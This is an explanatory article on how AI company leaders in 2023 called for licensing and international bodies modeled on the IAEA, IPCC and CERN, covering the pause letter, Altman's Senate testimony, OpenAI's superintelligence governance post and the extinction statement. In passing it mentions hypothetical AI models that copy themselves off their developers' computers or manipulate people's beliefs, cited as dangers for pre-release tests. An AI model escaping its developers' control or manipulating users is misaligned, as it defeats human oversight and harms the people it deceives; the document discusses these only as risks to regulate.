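# AI company leaders' 2023 calls for international AI institutions

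## What led AI company leaders to ask for international rules in 2023?

In 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies asked governments to regulate their industry, and several also asked for international institutions to oversee it. Their proposals concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. They modeled the proposed institutions on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Sam Altman of OpenAI made his case to the US Senate in May, and OpenAI published a longer version that month. At the end of May, leaders of rival companies joined him in signing a one-sentence warning about human extinction. The calls faded in 2024 and came back in 2026. In July 2026 Dario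 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed a letter from more than a thousand AI company staff, which SiliconANGLE covered in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

### The companies and the people who ran them

People in the field call these companies "labs", and their chief executives and founders the lab leaders. Four labs matter most here.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Elon Musk, a cofounder and its biggest early donor, left the board in 2018 and later attacked the company for opening a for-profit arm and taking billions of dollars from Microsoft (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*). Altman was OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.

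Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were among the founders of DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and was bought by Google in 2014. DeepMind was famous for AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis stayed at DeepMind, but Suleyman left and in 2022 co-founded Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. He later became head of AI at Microsoft.

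Anthropic was a breakaway from OpenAI. Dario Amodei ran it as chief executive, with his sister Daniela Amodei as president.

OpenAI and DeepMind both said their goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Few people outside the field were interested in this goal until late 2022.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the race

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, to collect users' feedback on its strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The estimate is rough because analysts at the bank UBS based it on web traffic data, but TikTok had taken about nine months to reach the same size, and Instagram two and a half years. Microsoft also announced another multi-billion-dollar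 investment in OpenAI that January.

Google had the most to lose. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors, and it had built strong language models. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, a March 2023 report in WIRED, says Google had kept these models from the public out of ethical concerns. After ChatGPT's release, the company declared a "Code Red". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have waited some months longer to launch a chatbot, because the product still had many problems (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

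In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge. Pichai promised that this would "significantly accelerate" progress. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that some employees had told Bloomberg that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms in order to catch up. This is the clearest evidence from those months of why a lab might want rules that bind everyone. A rival's release had changed what Google was willing to release, and a lab that held back alone could expect to lose users and investors to one that did not. The pressure was still there in December 2025, when Altman declared a code red at OpenAI over Google's Gemini 3.

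GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, made the question of rules more urgent. It scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). But GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the Advanced Placement English literature exam (2 out of 5), and its competitive programming rating stayed below the 5th percentile.

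Less noticed by the public was a result about prediction. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI's researchers fitted a simple curve to the final loss of much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used, and a and b are constants (b is negative, so loss falls as C grows). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the researchers accurately forecast its final loss from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. So a lab could be fairly confident that a bigger training run would produce a better model. But the researchers wrote that some specific abilities "remain hard to predict", so a lab could be less confident about what the model would be able to do, including whether it would have dangerous abilities.

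Outsiders could check little of this. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation and data, and gave two reasons, competition and safety.

The public also became more concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Even among people who had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 47%, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 23% to 15%. Pew found the same overall level of concern, 52%, in 2026, according to TechSpot.

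### Hassabis's warning and the pause letter

In an interview published on 12 January, Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023), Hassabis had already said that AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage civilization, and he urged competitors to be more careful. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, reversing an old Facebook motto. Three months later, in a message published by Google DeepMind (2023), he told his staff that the merged unit would need "to work with greater speed" and promised to build AI "safely and responsibly". A person could honestly say both things either because they believe that the careful lab has to stay in front or because they simply want to win.

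The loudest demand for restraint came from outside the big labs. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, wrote it in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

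The signatories also cited OpenAI's own recent statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased computation. They replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days after the press picked up the letter, staff at the Future of Life Institute suggested a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the pause would apply, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They added that they believed the labs themselves would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. This was the institute's guess, which no lab had confirmed.

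Musk signed the letter, as did Bengio, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The list of signatories started with more than 1,100 names and has since passed 31,000. Altman, Hassabis and Daniela Amodei did not sign. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). An OpenAI spokeswoman told WIRED that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety after training it and was not training GPT-5 at the time. Anthropic's spokesman called the debate helpful but did not endorse any proposal.

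Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the letter. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that doing so would be anti-competitive and terrible innovation policy. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton suspected that the letter would end up helping the companies by feeding the hype about their products. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, saw the danger as the concentration of power in human hands, and thought talk of "too powerful" AI was a distraction. Kahn reported all three reactions on the day the story broke, and critics raised similar objections to almost every later proposal.

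No major lab paused. Futurism wrote in 2025 that the letter "pretty much did nothing". That seems right about the labs' training plans, but the letter did present lab leaders with a concrete demand just as governments began asking them what they wanted.

### From the White House to the world

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met Altman, Dario Amodei, Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella; President Biden dropped by. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed being open with policymakers and the public, testing AI systems, and protecting those systems from attackers. The executives committed only to further talks. The government was already treating a very small group of firms as the ones to talk to. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was not invited, because the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", according to an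 official quoted by Fortune (2023).

All this was domestic. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the argument for going further most clearly. People can use AI products from other countries, and accidents or attacks can spread across borders, so a country with strict rules remains exposed to models built elsewhere. Governments also fear that they will lose an advantage over their rivals if they regulate. Competition had pushed Google to hurry, and it could also lead states to regulate their own companies too lightly.

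### What the IAEA, the IPCC and CERN do

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its inspectors visit declared sites, measure the nuclear material there and compare the results with the state's records. They enter under agreements that states sign with the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign these agreements. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot impose sanctions, and national regulators, not the agency, license reactors.

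The IPCC, which two UN bodies created in 1988, reviews published research on climate change and does none of its own. Scientists volunteer to do the reviews, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. A full cycle of reports takes five years or more, but afterwards governments find it hard to dispute findings that their own delegates accepted. The panel has no power to regulate emissions, and its reports do not recommend particular policies.

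CERN is a laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could easily afford alone. Its member states still fund it jointly. It does no military work and publishes its results, but it has no authority over physicists elsewhere. Likewise, a "CERN for AI" could add a public project to the private ones, but could not by itself make any company stop its own work.

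### Four things an international body could do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international institutions. For following the proposals of 2023, four are enough.

| Function | What the body would do | Closest precedent | Difficulties that Ho and colleagues foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Review research and report to governments | IPCC | Little research to assess; political pressure on the findings |
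| Do research | Pool money, staff and computing power | CERN | Access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from the labs |
| Set standards | Write rules for training, testing and release | International Civil Aviation Organization | Rules that lag behind the technology |
| Inspect and enforce | Check compliance and act on breaches | IAEA (inspection) | Getting states to join; monitoring across geopolitical divides |

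The demands on states and companies grow steeply towards the bottom of the table. A lab leader can welcome an IPCC for AI without accepting any limit on the next model. Inspection requires verification, a way for each party to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it, and enforcement requires someone willing to punish a breach. Even the IAEA only inspects and leaves punishment to others. A leader who asked for "an IAEA for AI" might have meant a lot or a little, depending on which of the agency's functions he had in mind.

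### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2023

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **December 2022:** Google declares a "Code Red".
- **12 January 2023:** Time publishes its interview with Hassabis.
- **6 February 2023:** Google announces Bard.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases its chatbot Claude.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter; the press reports it a week later.
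- **20 April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind and Google Brain.
- **4 May 2023:** Harris meets four chief executives at the White House.
- **16 May 2023:** Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- **22 May 2023:** OpenAI publishes its post on the governance of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in most domains.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
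- **18 July 2023:** The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **17–22 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within five days.
- **6 December 2023:** Google announces its first Gemini model.
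- **8 December 2023:** EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act.

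## What did OpenAI's leaders propose in May 2023?

On 16 May, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a federal agency to license the most capable AI models. Developers would need the government's permission to train or release such a model, and the government could revoke that permission. On 22 May, Altman and fellow cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post calling for an international authority over superintelligence. The two proposals overlap, but some of what Altman told the senators is hard to reconcile with the post.

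### A friendly hearing

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, read by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. Many senators then brought up social media, which they felt Congress had failed to regulate in time. They wanted to do better with AI, and the industry seemed to want regulation too. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

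Two other witnesses testified with Altman. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor of psychology and neuroscience, had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of chatbots. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

Blumenthal read Altman his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and noted that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction in that answer, though he was more direct in the post.

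### The license and the agency

John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. He told them to assume that some "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Altman gave the most concrete account of his proposal in reply:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.
2. A set of safety standards would include tests that a model has to pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate", which means copying itself and getting the copies off its developer's computers.
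3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme. "I love my current job," Altman said.

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. Altman agreed with the comparison, and agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. He was softer in his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements", along with incentives to comply. Registration is much weaker than licensing, because a developer only has to tell the government about a model, and the government cannot use a register to stop a release.

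Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated. Altman said the easiest way was to set a compute threshold, though the number would have to change, and would fall as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman cited a model that could persuade or manipulate people and one that could help create new biological agents.

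Altman's first example, a model that "can influence a person's beliefs", is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. He had just told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing for systems closer to AGI, "not for what these models are capable of today", but a threshold based on this example would probably have covered GPT-4. Earlier that morning he had called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away. Marcus had cited an early study which found that language models with opinions change the views of the people who use them. Altman had asked to send a considered answer later, but Ossoff would not let him.

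Altman also did not provide a list of the specific tests that a model has to pass before release, which Kennedy had requested in a written follow-up. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on 22 June that OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times, its staff judged whether their understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point. An internal safety board reviewed models that seemed much more capable than earlier ones, but not models comparable to those already released. He enclosed OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4.

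Five weeks after Altman proposed that an agency enforce specific tests, OpenAI candidly acknowledged that it was still deciding partly by judgment, which was understandable in such a young field. An agency founded in 2023 would therefore have had to write its standards almost from scratch, and many of the people able to write them worked for the companies that needed the licenses. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, had warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. He counted five regulatory failures for every success and named the IAEA among his examples.

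*Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI the week of the hearing, said Altman's proposal "isn't ready for prime time". Altman more or less conceded this in June, when he wrote that there were still "many open questions", including how to define the models that would need a license and how to spare smaller firms.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked about the six-month pause. Altman rejected what he called a "calendar-clock pause" and said that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months anyway. He said that a model should instead meet safety standards "before training". Since a model can't be tested before it is trained, he presumably meant that a lab should have to show that its current model is safe before it trains the next one. No senator followed up on this, although it would be a serious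 restriction.

Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it might slow American companies down enough for China to get ahead, or burden start-ups with costs that only companies like OpenAI could afford. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He worried that rules would keep small companies out without really changing anything else. Hawley thought industries nearly always capture their regulators, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he pointed out that they can take a decade.

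### "Something global"

Durbin pointed out that a national agency would have no power over AI built abroad. Altman said that "the U.S. should lead here and do things first", but that "to be effective, we do need something global". He admitted that this sounded naive, and gave the IAEA as a precedent.

He then explained why he thought it could work. Labs train frontier models on large numbers of GPUs, a type of specialized chip, and only a few competitive GPUs exist. The United States has influence over the supply chain for these chips and over the leading AI companies, so it could set standards that other countries "would need to collaborate with". The implied reasoning is that a foreign lab cannot build a frontier model without the chips, so whoever controls them can attach conditions to them.

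This argument relies on leverage, so it fits poorly with the IAEA comparison. States consent to IAEA inspections, but under Altman's scheme other governments might accept American standards to avoid losing their supply of chips. That threat would also give them a strong reason to make their own.

When Graham brought up China, Altman loosened the idea further. He said it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", so long as some set of controls had global effect. So that morning, "something global" had meant both a body like the IAEA and American rules that had effects abroad. His written statement doesn't make clear which he meant, because in it he only asked policymakers to consider licensing "on a global scale" and "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms". The law firm Pillsbury simplified Altman's position when it told its clients that he and Marcus had supported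 an international regulator modeled on the IAEA.

### What Marcus and IBM wanted instead

Marcus asked for more than Altman did. He wanted a Cabinet-level agency in Washington, an international agency, and perhaps eventually a neutral research body like CERN for AI safety. He modeled his licensing proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers would have to make a "safety case" to outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. A "nimble monitoring agency" would keep checking products after release and could recall them.

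Marcus also argued that companies might support global rules for commercial reasons. Training a model is expensive, and if every country set its own requirements, a company might have to train 190 versions. When asked how an international body would get its authority, he said the question was above his pay grade.

Altman and Marcus differed mainly over what should trigger a review. Altman would have based it on what a model could do, and Marcus on how many people would use it. Marcus repeatedly mentioned products released to 100 million people without any external check. ChatGPT had reached about that many users by January, so it would have needed a review under Marcus's rule but no license under Altman's. Marcus had little trust in the companies in general, whose plan, he said, "boils down to 'Trust us.'" But he told the senators that, sitting next to Altman, he found Altman's fears plainly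 sincere.

Montgomery disagreed with both of them. IBM wanted "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses and regulate them most strictly. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI. For high-risk uses, they would also have to test for bias and other harms and publish the results in some form. She thought the draft EU AI Act took much the same approach. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." Existing regulators could act at once in their own fields, and a bank that discriminates in lending is already responsible, whether or not it uses AI to decide.

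She made some concessions under questioning, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. She told Graham that some tools might "potentially" need a license, and agreed with Chris Coons of Delaware that existing regulators lacked resources and powers. She replied "Oh, absolutely" when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked if she could also imagine a need for a specialized agency.

Hirono had a good objection to IBM's approach, precision regulation. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to classify by use. Altman's test case is even harder for IBM's approach, because a model that copies itself off its developer's computers might do so before anyone has used it. Unlike Altman's license, though, precision regulation would have done something about harms that people were already suffering in 2023.

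The senators mostly preferred the agency. Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Tech Brew (2025) reported that two years later, Altman told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous".

### "Governance of superintelligence"

In OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wrote that the world could not simply react to problems as they came up, because of "the possibility of existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). They then set out three things they thought necessary.

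The three founders proposed that the leading developers coordinate, and gave two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project "that many current efforts become part of", or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organization, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

The joint project would have changed the industry more than anything else a lab leader had suggested, but the founders described it in only half a sentence. They did not say whether OpenAI would join, who would own the results, or what would happen to Microsoft's investment and to the efforts that stayed outside.

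The speed limit is easier to write down. If K₀ is the capability of the best model today and g is the agreed yearly growth, then the most capable model allowed after t years is:

K(t) = K₀(1 + g)^t

Nobody had a measure of capability. GPT-4 had far outdone GPT-3.5 on law exams but not on English literature exams, so the measured growth depended on the exam. The parties could instead limit computation, which they can measure, but better algorithms would then let capability grow faster than the agreed rate. If the agreed rate were zero, the limit would be a pause. Altman had told Hawley that the pause letter was framed wrongly, but six days later he signed a proposal that could include a pause. He might have answered that a limit is more useful when an organization can enforce it.

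The founders proposed an international authority, writing that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts." It would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set how securely they had to be kept. The founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use could do much to make this practical.

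The IAEA has only some of these powers and leaves the rest to national regulators. The founders wanted an authority with the regulators' powers too, so it would be more powerful than "something like an IAEA" suggests. But they kept its remit narrow, saying it should deal with existential risk and leave matters such as "defining what an AI should be allowed to say" to individual countries.

OpenAI's leaders also suggested two steps toward the international authority. Companies could first voluntarily adopt some of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then implement the requirements.

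OpenAI's founders called the technical problem of making superintelligence safe an open research question that they and others were working hard on. They did not say what should happen if someone was ready to build superintelligence before that question was answered.

The founders proposed an exemption that covered everything OpenAI was selling. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. At the hearing, Blumenthal had asked about independent testing labs that would put something like nutrition labels on AI products. Altman had called it "a great idea" and said that independent audits were very important. Perhaps he meant voluntary audits, but a senator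 could easily have taken him to mean compulsory ones.

The founders added that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behavior of AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to arrange this.

Finally, they gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they believed that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", since the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was growing fast. Stopping it, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

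This second reason also weakens the case for their own proposal. If falling costs and more builders make superintelligence hard to stop, they also make it hard to inspect. An authority that tracked computing power everywhere and enforced a speed limit would need much of the surveillance that stopping development would require. The best defense of the proposal is that there were still few very large training runs in 2023, so an authority could watch those without watching everyone. That defense weakens as costs fall, which is a reason to start early, yet the post says such an authority would be needed "eventually".

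### One run above the threshold and one below

Neither text gives a number for the threshold, so suppose that governments set it at ten times the computation used for GPT-4. One lab plans a run 30 times as large as GPT-4's, and a second lab plans one the same size as GPT-4's. Under the combined proposals from the hearing and the post, the two labs would face roughly the following.

| Stage | Run of 30 times GPT-4 | Run the size of GPT-4 |
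|---|---|---|
| Voluntary steps | The lab tests for dangerous abilities, invites auditors and tightens security, if it wants to. No law punishes a refusal. | Nothing new |
| National law | The lab needs a license. Its model has to pass the safety tests, and independent experts check the results. The agency can revoke the license. | No license or compulsory audit; ordinary law applies |
| International authority | Inspectors examine the system and test it against common standards. They can limit its release and demand better security. A yearly growth limit, if there is one, may delay the run. | Nothing new |

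At the second stage, the first lab can avoid the law by moving to a country that doesn't have one, which is the argument for a third stage. The second lab faces no new restrictions at any stage, although its model is as capable as the one that started the argument.

Suppose also that better algorithms halve the computation needed for any given ability each year (again an invented figure). After two years, a run using 7.5 times GPT-4's computation produces the same abilities as the 30-times run did at the start, but needs no license. To keep covering the same abilities, the threshold has to fall from its starting value T₀ to T₀/2^n after n years. After four years it is 0.625 times GPT-4's computation, and the second lab's run is above it.

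Governments would then have to either leave some dangerous models unlicensed or license the start-ups that Altman wanted to exempt. His preferred capability threshold avoids this problem, but a lab can't know for certain what a model can do until after training it, which is too late to apply for permission to train. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss in advance, but not all of its abilities. A workable law would probably need both thresholds. Labs would have to apply before training any model that used more than a set amount of computation, and governments would then decide whether they could release it based on its capabilities.

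### What the two texts leave open

The threshold is the best-known gap in the proposal, but which countries would be members is at least as important. The founders named no country. Graham told Altman that no world body would get this right without dealing with China, and Altman answered with his point about controls with global effect. The post is consistent with both a body of democracies that controlled the chips and a body that included China, though these would be very different institutions.

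The founders also did not specify sanctions. They proposed an international authority that could restrict a deployment, but did not say what would happen if a lab ignored the restriction, or if the lab's own government supported the lab. By contrast, the agency in the Senate proposal would revoke the license, and the IAEA can at least report a state to the UN Security Council.

The ten-year forecast implies that the authority should exist by about 2033, or earlier if it is to inspect the systems that lead up to superintelligence. But the founders did not tie the second or third stage to a year or an event, such as a model failing a particular test. A company could therefore stay at the voluntary stage indefinitely and still be following the plan.

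It is also unclear how an American license would relate to the international authority. The US agency might enforce common standards at home, as national regulators do in aviation. The authority might issue its own permissions, so that a lab would need two. Or American standards might become the world's, as the chip argument implies. The outcome when Washington approves a model and the authority does not would depend on the arrangement. Altman did not clear this up in June, when Durbin asked him in writing which regulations he supported. He endorsed efforts to harmonize the rules emerging in different countries and repeated his support for licensing future models, but did not mention an international authority.

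## What did the leaders of other AI companies sign and propose?

On 30 May 2023, eight days after OpenAI's founders proposed an international authority, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI, but they did not agree on an institution to address the risk. Over the next five months, Hassabis, Amodei and Suleyman backed their own plans, most of them weaker than OpenAI's, and the big companies disagreed about whether the United States should license AI.

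### The extinction statement

Apart from a short preamble and the signatories' names, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center is a San Francisco non-profit founded by Dan Hendrycks.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when Roose (2023) broke the news in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Besides the three chief executives, the signatories included Suleyman, Sutskever, Daniela Amodei, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and several senior people at Google. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and the organizers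 noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader from Meta had.

People from outside the AI industry also signed, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a former UN disarmament chief, the climate writer Bill McKibben and US congressman Ted Lieu. The Chinese signatories mattered because any international body would eventually need China's participation, although they were professors speaking for themselves.

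David Krueger, a machine learning professor now at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. He had entered the field about a decade earlier, already worried about extinction and hoping the experts would have good reasons not to worry. He found that hardly anyone had thought about it. For most of his career, he said, the subject was taboo and researchers feared losing their jobs if they raised it.

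This history explains why the statement is so short. The organizers wrote in the preamble that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A researcher may keep quiet about a worry for years without realizing that colleagues share it, and a public list of names lets them see that they do. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The organizers first showed it to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the labs.

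Hendrycks deliberately left remedies out of the statement because he thought "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message and lose signatures. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance, but Fortune (2023) noted that the 22-word statement had little room for more.

### From a priority to an institution

The statement is easy to sign partly because so little follows from it. To get from there to, say, an IAEA for AI, someone has to argue for several further steps:

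1. Reducing the risk of extinction from AI is a global priority. (All the signatories accepted this.)
2. Companies and national governments, each acting alone, will not reduce the risk enough.
3. A particular international body would reduce it further, and would do so better than the alternatives.
4. The body would not cause harms that outweigh this, such as entrenching a few companies or spreading dangerous technology.

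The conclusion that governments should build the body follows only if one accepts the earlier steps. A signatory could accept only the first step and conclude that labs should spend more on safety research. Another could also accept the second and call for a worldwide halt. Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed the pause letter in March, while Altman had told the Senate that it was framed wrongly. All three could sign the same 22-word statement without changing their minds.

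The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also leaves open nearly every choice about how to handle AI, because the world handles these two dangers very differently. Governments deal with pandemics mainly through national health services and the World Health Organization, which cannot make a country admit its inspectors. They deal with nuclear weapons through arms treaties between rivals, IAEA inspections and the threat of retaliation.

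Hendrycks came closest to a specific proposal, though he did not say which institutions he wanted. In the press release, he called for "global action" and for the world to "set up institutions" before AI risks caught it off guard, and he cited cooperation against nuclear war as the level of effort required. Altman and Sutskever had already published their own proposal, but signing the statement did not commit Hassabis and Amodei to it.

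### What the critics said

The most common complaint was that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* that such talk drew the attention of the public and regulators away from exploited labor, stolen data and AI's energy use. Four AI researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, made a similar argument in their essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*.

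Hendrycks answered that it would be reckless either to focus only on present harms or to ignore them. He had said in the press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. The critics assumed that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. That may be true of news coverage or a senator's time, but they gave little evidence for it. A testing law could well cover both. Amodei proposed one in July that listed weapons first among its tests and included bias, privacy and misinformation further down.

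The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan posed a more awkward challenge in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company leaders who signed should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories instead thought the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, then more urgent risks should come first. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories held the second view.

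Hassabis told The Guardian in October that current systems posed no such risk but that "the next few generations" might, once they had abilities such as planning and memory, so his view fits neither description. Someone who expects trouble in several years has good reason to start building institutions that take time to build, and no reason to close a data center now. But he should explain what would make him close it later. Neither the statement nor OpenAI's post did so. On this point, the complaint that the statement asked nothing of its signatories was correct, whereas the pause letter had at least demanded that its readers stop something.

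Other critics saw the warning as marketing. The technology columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that for a man in Altman's position, doomsaying about AI's terrifying power "serves your marketing strategy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the center's funding was opaque and speculated about a link with the executives' calls for regulation. The center did not immediately respond when the newspaper asked who funded it. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to men shouting "hold me back!" in a fight they don't intend to have, but wrote in an email to Popular Science that most of the signatories mean well.

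Many of the signatories were academics with no AI product to sell, and Hinton had just quit his job at Google. This is decent evidence that the belief was sincere and widespread among experts. It is weak evidence about the executives' motives, since they could have shared the belief and also enjoyed the publicity. The organizers also had some connection to the industry. Time reported that Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, which Musk launched in July 2023.

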